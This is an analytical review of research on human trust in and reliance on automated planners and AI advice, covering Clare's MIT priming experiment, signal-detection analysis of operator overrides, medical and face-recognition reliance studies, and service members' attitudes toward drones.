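People who think of automation in all-or-none terms lose more trust after errors, as Huber, Lee and colleagues found in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). In the rule, they have a larger *a* after a failure. Suppose two operators both have a trust of 0.9 when the planner produces a bad schedule. With an *a* of 0.2, trust falls to 0.72, and with an *a* of 0.6, it falls to 0.36. Both operators would have scored the same on a questionnaire about their trust in the planner before the failure.

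*Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of people's confidence in a robot's threat assessments, found that all-or-none thinking was among the most robust predictors of low trust. The paper suggests that people who think this way may lose trust quickly in military and security work, where machines must judge from incomplete information and are likely to make some errors. For them, a briefing that describes occasional errors as normal might be more useful than one that praises the planner.

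Briefings may have the opposite problem with new users who assume that machines are perfect. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* describes this assumption as a common starting point for people who have no evidence about a system.

### Evidence the operator never sees

Under the updating rule, an operator's attitude changes with the number of observations she makes, not the hours she works. An operator who opens one proposal in five needs 50 prompts to make ten observations. In ten minutes of an MIT session with a prompt every 120 seconds, she would have opened about one proposal, and the gap of 0.4 in the example would have shrunk only to 0.32. She could still learn something from the vehicles' movements, but she would not know which of the schedules she rejected or left unopened would have worked.

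In an experiment described in Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation*, the automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Under the updating rule, trust should eventually have risen too, but it kept falling even after the automation had stopped making mistakes. One explanation the researchers offer is that people learned early on that the advice was not worth considering, and then considered it less and less. If so, the later improvement hardly affected their judgement.

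*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured people's trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives. Trust rose over the first interactions, fell after a malfunction, and recovered as the drive continued. In one experiment, people with a more transparent system showed no such fall. After a fault, a person in an automated car continues to experience its driving, whereas someone who receives advice can stop reading it. The ability to avoid advice might explain why the results differ, but the systems also differed in other ways, including how often they failed.

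The planner's designers could reduce this problem by showing operators how the schedules they ignored would have turned out. Without such feedback, an operator who is rightly sceptical of the planner on her first day may still distrust it a month later because she hasn't noticed that an upgrade has improved it.

### Clare's model of the operator

Clare's 2013 thesis builds the updating process into a simulation of a person supervising OPS-USERS, the same planning system as in the 2010 experiment. In the model, the operator compares how fast the vehicles are covering new ground with how fast she expected them to. Let *G* be the shortfall as a share of her expectation. With Clare's baseline settings, she rates the planner's capability at

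*C* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(12(*G* − 0.13)))

This is about 0.83 when the vehicles exactly meet her expectations, 0.50 when they fall 13% short, and 0.12 when they fall 30% short. A moderate disappointment can therefore greatly lower her opinion of the planner.

Her trust, *T*, then moves toward *C* at a rate of (*C* − *T*) / 410 per second, which is the updating rule in continuous form. An *a* of 0.2 corresponds to one observation about every 90 seconds. If two operators agree about the planner's capability, a difference in their initial trust halves in under five minutes. Clare chose 410 by fitting the model to data from earlier missions.

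The simulated operator also gradually comes to expect the performance she perceives, so an operator who expected little can be pleasantly surprised by a mediocre planner, and one who expected too much can get used to it.

In the model, "observed performance" can fall even when the planner is as good as before, because vehicles cover less new ground as the map fills up. When they have searched half of it, they find unsearched cells at half the original rate. An operator who judges the planner by this rate may therefore lose trust in it.

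Trust affects performance in the model because less trusting operators create more search tasks, which compensate for the planner's short planning horizon until the operator becomes overloaded. Clare therefore expected a negative briefing to improve performance. The model predicted that operators would cover 68.6% of the map after a negative briefing, 62.7% after none and 60.3% after a positive one.

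### The priming experiment

To test these predictions, Clare recruited 48 students and researchers at MIT, aged 18 to 32, and split them into three groups of 16. After a slide tutorial, one group read a positive passage about the planner, one read a negative passage and one read nothing. Psychologists call this kind of preparation priming. Everyone also had a 15-minute practice session and then carried out two 20-minute missions.

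Each passage consisted of a statistic and six real comments from people who had used the same planner in an earlier experiment. The positive passage stated that 87% of users had found the planner fast enough. In its comments, users called the system quick, intuitive and fun, and one recalled usually just accepting the planner's schedules. The negative passage stated that 53% had disagreed with the planner's schedules and wanted to assign tasks by hand. In its comments, users complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle, chose the wrong aircraft, and had to be tricked into doing things.

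The passages therefore differed in content as well as tone. Most of the praise was about speed and ease of use, while the complaints were about the quality of the schedules. A person who read that others had to trick the planner also learned a possible way to work with it. Any change in behaviour could have come from this information rather than from a change in trust.

Every two minutes during the missions, a window appeared in which participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to perform, and how much they trusted the planner. After both missions, they completed the 12-statement trust checklist.

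#### Trust rose, but coverage did not change

The positive passage raised trust, as intended. Before the missions, people who had read it reported 13.8% more trust than those who had read nothing (*p* = 0.010) and 20.7% more than those who had read the negative passage (*p* = 0.002). During the missions, the differences were 14.9% and 24.2%. The negative passage did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing, either before or during the missions.

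Clare suggests that what others say may lead people to trust automation more, but that people may have to work with it themselves before they trust it less. The practice session could also explain the result, since the complaints would have told participants little new if everyone had already seen some of the planner's faults.

By the final questionnaire, the groups no longer differed significantly (*p* = 0.37), and Clare concluded that the effect of priming does not last. But the ratings during the missions show that it lasted longer than his model implies. If trust had converged at the model's rate, the average difference over the two missions would have been only about a sixth of the initial one. Instead, it was at least as large as before the missions. The effect also may not have disappeared by the end, because the final questionnaire used different questions and, with 16 people per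 group, could have missed a moderate difference.

The difference in trust did not translate into a difference in the main measure of performance:

| | Negative passage | No passage | Positive passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered, predicted | 68.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| Area covered, observed | 62.9% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Targets found | 86.6% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

The observed differences in area were almost exactly what one would expect if priming had no effect (*p* = 0.98).

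The negative group made serious mistakes more often. In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or attacked a hostile one before the rules allowed it, and 11 of those missions were in the negative group. At two points in the mission, that group was also 61% and 46% slower than the positive group to answer messages. Clare thinks that these operators had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood the rules about when to fire.

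Because each person carried out two missions, the 11 missions with mistakes could have come from as few as six people. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about deliberately discouraging operators, because a briefing that makes them watch the planner more closely may leave them less time for their other tasks.

#### A chart that was meant to raise expectations

Clare also tried to change what people expected. A chart on the screen showed the area each participant had covered against a red line, which the training material described as the average of previous users. In fact, half of the participants saw the average of a low-performing group, which had covered 53.2% of the map by the end, and the other half saw the average of a high-performing group, which had covered 76.6%. The model predicted that the high line would make people disappointed with the planner, so they would intervene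 more and cover more of the map.

The high line discouraged people instead. Those who saw it were 30% less confident about their own performance and expected less of the system than those who saw the low line. In written comments, 79% of them mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the low-line group. Neither trust in the planner nor the area covered differed significantly between the groups. Some participants blamed the planner, but one said the chart made them feel bad about themselves, and another gave up using it.

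Telling operators what a planner can achieve might lower their confidence in themselves without affecting their trust in the planner. Earlier experiments compared trust with self-confidence to explain when people use automation, so a briefing could change behaviour by changing either one.

#### The result among gamers

Clare also looked separately at the 18 participants who played computer or video games at least once a week. His original hypotheses did not cover this group. He added the analysis because frequent players had been less busy during the missions and because, by chance, more of them were in the low-line group.

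Six gamers had read the positive passage, five the negative one and seven neither. During the missions, the positively primed gamers reported 35% more trust than the negatively primed ones (for example, 5.4 rather than 4.0 on the seven-point scale would be a difference of this size). They also covered about 10% less of the map, averaging 59.6% compared with 66.0%.

Their behaviour fits the idea that trust caused the difference. The negatively primed gamers asked for new schedules more often (*p* = 0.015) and created more search tasks (*p* = 0.036). They also seemed to spend less time studying each schedule, though the difference was marginal. Clare had found the same pattern among the most successful operators in an earlier experiment.

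The difference in area covered was also marginal (*p* = 0.086), and this *p*-value may overstate the evidence because the 12 missions in one group came from only six people and the 10 in the other from only five. If the missions were independent, the standard error of the 6.4-point difference would be about 3.8 points. If each person performed equally well in both missions, it would be about 5.3 points, and the difference would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Another comparison, among gamers who saw the low line, was significant (*p* = 0.046), but it included only eight missions in each group.

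*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Cummings and Repenning, 2015) presents this finding much more confidently. Its abstract states that priming gamers to lower their initial trust improved performance by 10% compared with priming them to have higher trust. It omits the marginal *p*-value and the fact that area covered did not differ across the whole sample.

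The phrase about lowering trust is also doubtful. Gamers who read the negative passage did not report significantly less trust than gamers who read nothing, either before the missions (*p* = 0.78) or during them (*p* = 0.59). The positive passage did change trust. The experiment therefore supports the advice not to oversell a planner to gamers more than the advice to make them sceptical. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) made the opposite reading more likely by describing both unprimed and positively primed gamers as trusting the planner too much.

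Among the 30 nongamers, priming changed reported trust but not behaviour or performance. Clare also compared 15 nongamers who began with high trust to four who began with low trust. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they intervened or how much of the map they covered, but a group of four is too small to rule out a difference.

Clare offers two explanations for why only gamers responded. Gamers may trust automation too much unless something makes them cautious, or the complaints may have reminded them of how they manipulate software in games. Another possibility is that nongamers were too busy to act on their doubts. Gamers could handle the interface faster, so they had time to act when they distrusted a schedule.

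### Whether gaming marks skill or attitude

The 2010 experiment found that gamers collaborated more with the planner and performed better as a result. In the priming experiment, gaming had almost no correlation with the area covered (0.008), though gamers spent slightly more of the time tracking the targets they had found (0.21). These results are easier to reconcile if gaming reflects several things.

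The clearest difference is in speed. People who played more video games were busy for less of the mission (a correlation of −0.45) and spent less time on each schedule (−0.29). Gamers may therefore have answered more prompts in 2010 because they were quick rather than because they liked the planner.

The evidence about attitude is weaker. Gaming correlated at 0.22 with trust during the missions, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Clare reports this as significant (*p* = 0.037), but again counts missions rather than people. For 48 people, a correlation of that size would have a *p*-value of about 0.14, whereas the correlation with being busy would remain clearly significant. Gamers began the missions with more trust than nongamers, but as they gained experience, their trust fell to the nongamers' level.

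A larger study also found signs that experienced gamers differ in both skill and attitude. In *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress* (Lin, Wohleber and colleagues, 2015), 101 people supervised several simulated aircraft for an hour, under different workloads and levels of automation. Experienced gamers did better on a demanding surveillance task, were more engaged, and reported less distress and worry. They also trusted the automation more when conditions were demanding.

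This could mean that gamers are easily satisfied with automation, or that they understood when they needed help. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) provide some support for the second explanation. They found that people with more gaming expertise relied less on an aid of low reliability, whereas someone who simply favoured automation would be expected to rely on it more. Gamers in Clare's experiment also lowered their trust after working with an imperfect planner. If gamers tend to start with high trust but adjust it well, a questionnaire given before the mission would be a misleading guide to their later behaviour.

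Other studies mostly support an advantage in skill for gamers. In *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload* (2022), 49 people each completed nine simulated search-and-rescue missions with drones. Those with more gaming experience performed better on several measures and reported a lower workload. Nearly all the differences between men and women disappeared once the researchers accounted for gaming. Lin, Wohleber and colleagues also found no disadvantage for women with the same gaming experience as men. An air force that selected operators by gaming history might therefore favour men without directly testing the abilities it needed.

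Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues tested whether gamers plan better routes because they are better at one of those abilities, visualising objects in space. This ability explained the link between gaming and route planning among operators of ground vehicles, but not among operators of aircraft. The gaming skills that help may differ between vehicles.

Gamers may also be better at judging their own decisions. Smithsonian Magazine's *Could Video Gamers Make Better Drone Pilots* describes a study by Jacqueline Wheatcroft and Mike Jump that compared gamers with flight-simulation experience, private pilots, professional pilots and non-pilots. According to the University of Liverpool, gamers and professional pilots were the most confident, but gamers were less overconfident overall, and their confidence continued to match their accuracy as decisions became more dangerous. All the groups were more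 confident when they left a decision to the automation than when they intervened.

None of these studies assigned people to play games, so they cannot show whether games teach the skills or attract people who already have them. They do show that asking whether someone is a gamer is a poor substitute for measuring their attitude. An experiment could separate skill from attitude by measuring speed on the interface and trust in automation before the first mission, then testing whether gaming still predicted anything after accounting for both.

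### Briefings about a system's limits

Clare's passages mixed opinion with information, but a more recent experiment varied only the information. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the United Kingdom, none of them doctors, to judge an AI system that classifies photographs of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable its prediction was likely to be, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its quality.

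Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had examples of confident predictions, one had examples of unconfident predictions, and one had an example of each. The fifth also had both kinds of example, and showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's answer.

Only demonstrating a limitation of the AI reliably affected how closely people's case-by-case judgements matched its actual performance. Choosing encouraging or discouraging examples did not. For an automated planner, the equivalent might be showing operators a map where the vehicles neglect a distant corner because the software plans only four waypoints ahead. This would tell operators where to look for errors, whereas a general warning that previous users were dissatisfied would not.

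The set of 15 cases each participant saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did, but participants' judgements did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases. They saw the AI's predictions but not the correct diagnoses, so they lacked the "observed performance" that the updating rule requires. A supervisor who approves schedules without learning how the alternatives would have turned out is in much the same position.

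## When following the plan improves results and when it does not

An operator who likes automation may approve more of a planner's proposals, but this improves results only if the extra plans she approves are better than what she would have done instead. Her attitude could make her readier to approve any plan, good or bad, and it could also change how well she tells good plans from bad ones.

Signal detection theory, a method of analysing yes-or-no judgements based on uncertain evidence, distinguishes between a person's criterion and sensitivity. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the person gives a particular response, such as rejecting a plan. Sensitivity is how well the person's responses separate good plans from bad ones. An operator who approves nearly every plan has a high criterion for rejecting plans, but her sensitivity may still be good if the few she rejects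 are mostly bad.

### When overriding pays

Suppose a planner's proposals are right 80% of the time, and the plans an operator makes to replace them are right 60% of the time. If she approves every proposal, 80% of the plans she uses will be right. If she replaces a random half of the proposals, 70% will be right.

Now suppose she rejects 40% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones. Of every 1,000 proposals, 800 are good and 200 are bad, so she rejects 80 of each. She keeps 720 good plans, and 96 of her 160 replacements are right, which makes 816, or 81.6%. That is slightly better than the 80% she would get by approving everything, even though half of her rejections are mistaken.

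She gains because she repairs more plans than she spoils. Let *p* be the planner's accuracy, *q* the accuracy of her replacements, *H* the share of bad plans she rejects and *F* the share of good plans she rejects. Overriding pays when

*q*(1 − *p*)*H* > (1 − *q*)*pF*

The left side is the share of all plans she repairs (48 in 1,000 here), and the right side is the share she spoils (32 in 1,000). If she rejected 15% of the good plans instead of 10%, she would spoil 48 and gain nothing. At 20%, she would spoil 64, and 78.4% of the plans would be right.

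Overrides that raise accuracy can also start to lower it when the planner improves. If the planner were right 90% of the time and she kept her habits, she would correct 24 plans in 1,000 and spoil 36, which would reduce accuracy to 88.8%.

The example assumes that her replacements are equally good whether or not the planner was right. In practice, missions that the planner gets wrong may also be hard for her. If her replacements for bad plans were right only 40% of the time, she would repair 32 bad plans and spoil 32 good ones, for no net gain.

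To calculate sensitivity, written *d*′, and the criterion, written *c*, researchers convert *H* and *F* to positions on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from its centre:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

For this operator, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so *d*′ is 1.03 and *c* is 0.77. Someone who rejects plans at random has a *d*′ of 0. The table shows what would happen if the operator's sensitivity stayed at 1.03 but her criterion changed, with the planner right 80% of the time and her replacement plans right 60% of the time.

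| Criterion (*c*) | Bad plans rejected | Good plans rejected | Plans right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54 | 15% | 2% | 81.2% |
| 0.77 | 40% | 10% | 81.6% |
| 0.33 | 57% | 20% | 80.5% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 30% | 78.7% |
| −0.51 | 85% | 50% | 74.2% |

At this level of sensitivity, overriding is no longer worthwhile once the operator rejects about 23% of the good plans. A more favourable attitude that only raised the criterion would considerably improve the results of an operator who began in the bottom row, but slightly worsen those of one who began in the second row.

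These calculations leave out the effort of checking. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable may be worse than no aid. It also cites an experiment in which people working with automation did worse than the automation would have done alone.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

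In most research on AI advice, people answer a question, see the advice and then answer again. If the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which is the change in the person's answer divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. For example, a pathologist who first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

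This measure shows how far people moved, but not whether they should have. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) also counted how often 28 pathology experts abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong AI advice, and found a rate of about 7%. More experienced experts depended less on the AI, but the study did not test attitudes toward it.

Two other measures take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps the original answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Someone who becomes more willing to accept any advice will score higher on relative AI reliance and lower on relative self-reliance, while better judgement about which advice to accept can raise both scores.

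Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, applied these measures to 223 dermatologists. Each judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, before and after seeing recommendations from an AI that was right about 19 of them. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 139 (10%) of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right. They kept their answer in 487 (86%) of the 569 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

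The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but it would have reached 79% if they had adopted every AI recommendation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the scoring counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, and the AI never gave such answers. Even so, they ignored much useful advice.

Both measures require people to give their own answer before they see the automation's. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected this first answer. But operators reviewing a planner's proposal usually have no plan of their own in mind. Researchers studying them would do better to include both good and bad plans and count how many of each the operators reject.

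### Attitudes and the use of right and wrong advice

In most recent experiments, people with favourable attitudes toward AI or automation accepted more wrong advice. In some, they also used more of the good advice, but there is little sign that they are better at telling good advice from wrong advice.

The results for Küper's dermatologists fit the pattern of a changed criterion. Those who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance (a correlation of about 0.24) and lower relative self-reliance (about −0.21). The article reports that trust explained 24.1% and 21% of the variation, but its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%.

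Propensity to trust technology affected reliance through trust in the AI. Each extra point on a five-point questionnaire was associated with about 2.5 percentage points more relative AI reliance and about 3 points less relative self-reliance. Across all 5,352 judgements, that would mean about 35 more corrected mistakes and 17 more abandoned right answers, a net gain in accuracy of a third of a percentage point.

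Trust had a clearer benefit when the aid was very accurate. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with a simulated facial recognition system. The researchers told them that the system was right 95% of the time. Before using it, participants rated their trust in it and their self-confidence. The more their trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more of the possible improvement they achieved (correlation of 0.32).

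But people who trusted the system caught fewer of its mistakes. Each participant saw it make two mistakes, and the 130 who had said they trusted it answered an average of 1.06 of those two pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 for the 30 who had not (*p* = 0.044). Without the system's advice, the two groups had done equally well on such pairs. Trust still helped overall because the mistakes were rare. Participants averaged 91.3% with the system's help, but would have scored 95% by copying all its answers.

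Sceptics were more accurate overall in a much larger experiment. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured people's attitudes toward AI and automation, and a week later invited them to an apparently unrelated task, which was to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People with favourable attitudes missed more of the wrong figures, while sceptics rejected more of the correct ones.

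The delay makes this unusually good evidence about prior attitudes, though only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had completed the attitude survey. The accuracy result is less general because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57% and someone who accepted everything 43%.

With so many errors, a sceptic can score higher than an enthusiast without being any better at spotting them. Suppose a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong figures and 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast with the same sensitivity rejects 50% of wrong figures and 15% of right ones. In this task, the sceptic would be right 70% of the time and the enthusiast 65%. If only one figure in five were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the enthusiast would be right 78% of the time.

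Beck and colleagues also found that people rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct value after each rejection. An operator who has to replace each plan she rejects faces similar extra work, so she could need stronger evidence that a plan is wrong before rejecting it, whatever her attitude toward automation.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that attitude may affect sensitivity. The study's 295 participants judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that supposedly came from either an AI or other people and was wrong half the time. Participants who disagreed more with the criticisms of AI in the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale had a lower *d*′. Among those who received AI guidance, *d*′ was 0.19 lower for each additional point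 of disagreement on the five-point scale (*p* = 0.008). At the group's average *d*′ of 0.87, that is a loss of about three percentage points in accuracy. Attitudes toward AI had no significant effect on *c*.

Pearson and colleagues define a "hit" as a correct answer given with correct guidance, and a "false alarm" as a wrong answer given with wrong guidance. Under these definitions, *d*′ measures how well people told right guidance from wrong, and *c* measures how readily they followed it. They instead describe *d*′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, and *c* as a tendency to answer "real". The published averages fit the measures as defined. The AI group agreed with 76% of the correct guidance and 45% of the incorrect guidance, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.85 and a *c* of −0.29, close to the reported 0.87 and −0.32.

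People with more favourable attitudes therefore seem to have been worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than more willing to accept both. The cause is uncertain because participants answered the attitude questions after the task. People who were poor at judging faces would also have found it harder to notice wrong guidance, whatever they thought of AI. Although the result was significant for AI guidance and not for human guidance, the researchers did not report a direct test of the difference.

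How often the advice was right helps to explain why the four experiments had different results. Trust was an advantage when the advice was right 95% of the time and made little difference at 79%. People with more favourable attitudes toward automation were less accurate when half or more of the advice was wrong. A planner in regular service should be closer to the first two cases, but it may be wrong as often as in the other two after a fault or in conditions its designers did not foresee.

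General attitudes may also have little effect on reliance. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports on 146 people whose first decision differed from an AI's recommendation. Their reliance on the advice correlated at 0.35 with trust in that advice, but at only 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.23) with general propensity to trust.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 medical studies, is more positive. It concludes that prior attitudes guided the acceptance of AI advice in 10 of 11 studies. But it counts confidence in one's own ability as an attitude, and some of the studies only inferred attitudes from how people treated advice labelled as AI or human. None of the 11 tested whether attitudes affected performance.

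People can also follow advice they say they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, volunteers distrusted human identification more than computer identification, but labels from the two sources biased their judgements equally. The labels did not reduce their ability to tell faces apart.

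### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have separately studied whether people in general prefer advice from algorithms or from other people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid algorithms even when they outperform people. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), this aversion is especially strong in people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake, even if they have also seen that it makes fewer mistakes than humans.

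Other experiments found algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic advice over human judgement. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* notes that people, particularly non-experts, can give algorithmic advice considerable weight, and that having even slight control over an imperfect algorithm can reduce people's aversion to it. Operators of OPS-USERS had that kind of control over their schedules.

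Later work has not confirmed a general aversion. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion (*d* = −0.21). They argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion in a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions.

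Another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, offers an explanation for the mixed results. As MIT Sloan reports, people tend to prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. They tend to avoid it if either condition is not met. Scheduling unmanned vehicles probably does not call for personal treatment, so operators' preferences may depend mainly on how capable they think the planner is.

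These averages don't show how individuals differ. If half the operators in a group approved 20% more plans because an AI had proposed them, and the other half approved 20% fewer, the average effect would be zero even though attitude had a large effect. An average aversion also doesn't mean that everyone is averse. If responses follow bell-shaped distributions whose averages differ by 0.21 standard deviations, about 42% of people would still respond to AI more favourably than the average person responds to the alternative.

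MIT's *How we really judge AI* interprets the second meta-analysis as evidence that people judge AI case by case rather than being generally for or against it. But comparing average preferences across tasks cannot rule out such general attitudes. Even if everyone prefers AI for sales forecasts to AI for medical care, some people might be more favourable than others towards AI in every task. Testing this would require giving the same people several tasks and checking whether those who follow AI most in one also do so in the rest.

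### Selecting operators by attitude

An armed force might want to recruit operators who like automation because people often ignore good advice. In Küper's study, dermatologists ignored 90% of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes, and in Carragher's study, people who trusted the facial recognition system gained more from it. If a planner is much better than its operators, operators who readily follow it should get better results.

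An operator chosen for her willingness to approve plans may add nothing. Carragher and colleagues make this point about people who confirm every decision, and add that a human–algorithm team should do better than either member alone. On OPS-USERS, operators who changed some schedules and added search tasks found more targets than the perfectly obedient operator. A force that wants every plan approved could save the operator's time by letting the planner act without approval.

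Others might avoid enthusiasts, since a supervisor's job is to catch the planner's errors. People with favourable attitudes missed more errors in Beck's experiment, and those who trusted the system missed more in Carragher's. Clare's gamers covered slightly less of the map after reading praise of the planner, which weakly suggests that the praise hurt their performance.

However, sceptics catch more errors partly because they reject more plans, good and bad. If the planner in the worked example were right 95% of the time, the operator who rejects 40% of bad plans and 10% of good ones would repair 12 plans in 1,000 and spoil 38. Her overrides would be worthwhile only if repairing a bad plan did more than about three times as much good as spoiling a good one did harm. This could easily be true when a bad plan might kill someone, but probably not when it only wastes fuel.

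Selecting applicants by their attitudes toward automation would do little to raise or lower reliance. If a questionnaire's correlation with reliance is 0.07, choosing the top-scoring tenth of applicants would raise average reliance by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Applicants could also guess which answers the recruiter wanted. Some attitudes change quickly with use. Of the 30 people who did not trust Carragher's system at first, 14 said after one session that they trusted it had helped them.

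People could also be selected for their skill at the task, but the evidence on this conflicts. Carragher's most successful participants were already good at matching faces and also trusted the system. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), by contrast, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI advice. Well-adjusted trust is not a reliable guide either. A study by Merritt and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found no evidence that people performed better or caught more of an aid's failures if they adjusted their trust as its reliability changed.

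Testing applicants on a mixture of good and bad plans would be more direct. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, which describes an assessment for organisations, argues that they should look for reliance that changes with the quality of the advice, not high trust. The test would have to be long, or contain an unrealistic share of bad plans. With 100 plans, 20 of them bad, an applicant who would reject 40% of bad plans in the long run could easily reject from 20% to 60% of those in the test. Narrowing that range to about 30–50% would take roughly 100 bad plans, or 500 plans in total at the planner's usual accuracy of 80%.

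## Attitudes of soldiers and the public toward military autonomy

Most participants in the experiments on following automation were students, paid volunteers or civilian professionals. Soldiers who use automated planners could think and behave differently because of their training and experience with military equipment. Public attitudes also matter because voters influence which autonomous systems a government buys and what it allows those systems to do. Researchers have surveyed both soldiers and the public, but few have observed soldiers deciding whether to accept a machine's advice.

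### Air strike controllers and drones

Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, discuss a survey experiment with about 450 US service members who help call in air strikes near their own positions. Some were joint terminal attack controllers, who direct the attacking aircraft, and others were joint fires observers, who supply information about targets. In 2014 and early 2015, they stated whether they would prefer a manned aircraft or a drone in various combat scenarios.

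Survey respondents tended to prefer manned aircraft, especially when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. Almost 90% chose manned aircraft in those scenarios, according to the researchers' first article on the survey, which *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes.

Macdonald and Schneider separate confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. A controller may have confidence without trust if she thinks a drone could hit the target but does not want to depend on it when her own life is at risk. In Lee and See's scheme, this "trust" would be closer to an intention than to an attitude.

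Macdonald and Schneider found no clear evidence that experience with drones corrects mistaken opinions about them. Controllers' preferences were not significantly related to service in Afghanistan or Iraq, or to having controlled an armed drone in combat. On average, respondents had worked with drones in 20% of the strikes and other missions they had controlled. Those above this average liked drones slightly more, but the difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.308).

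Personal contact with crews came closer to showing an effect. Controllers had met a manned aircraft's crew beforehand 12% of the time and a drone's crew 6% of the time. Among those who had more contact than average with drone crews, the share preferring drones doubled, as did the share with no preference (*p* = 0.115). This is weak evidence, because a few people are enough to double a small share. The lack of a clear effect of experience is also hard to interpret, because a drone that arrived late or lost its radio link would have confirmed a controller's low opinion.

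#### The dispute over old data

Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected that controllers choose aircraft for their capabilities and their crews' skill, whether the pilot is on board or remote. Macdonald and Schneider replied in February 2018 that they had set out to explain controllers' perceptions, whether or not those were accurate. They acknowledged that the data were a "snapshot" from 2014 and 2015, and that the time elapsed since might explain why others saw more trust.

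Two months later, Anderson and colleagues, a group that included several drone pilots, argued that this concession did not go far enough. The campaign against the Islamic State had begun in the summer of 2014, and drone crews had since gained experience, received better training and earned a reputation among ground troops. They compared the survey to a 1940 survey on aircraft carriers that was published in 1944 as a warning about them.

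They also cited controllers' past operations. In Sirte, Libya, over 70% of Reaper drone strikes were "danger close", meaning friendly troops were near enough to face a significant risk of injury. In Manbij, Syria, drones fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40% of all coalition strikes.

The Sirte figure is consistent with the survey. Suppose controllers wanted a drone for only 10 of every 100 danger-close strikes, and drones carried out just four other strikes. About 71% of drone strikes would then be danger close, even though controllers preferred manned aircraft for 90% of danger-close strikes. The Manbij figure is harder to reconcile with a strong aversion to drones, but controllers can use only the aircraft that are available, and a drone's small missile is often the only suitable weapon in a crowded street. Heavy use shows that controllers were willing to work with drones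 when the situation called for it, not that they preferred them.

Some other objections concern who took part. Joint fires observers have no authority to control a strike, and about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are themselves aircrew from manned aircraft, who might favour manned aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider also used snowball sampling, in which respondents suggest further respondents, so the sample may contain groups of friends with similar views. This makes the 90% a poor estimate for controllers in general, even in 2014. Anderson and colleagues offered to repeat the survey with controllers who train others, if the questions proved suitable.

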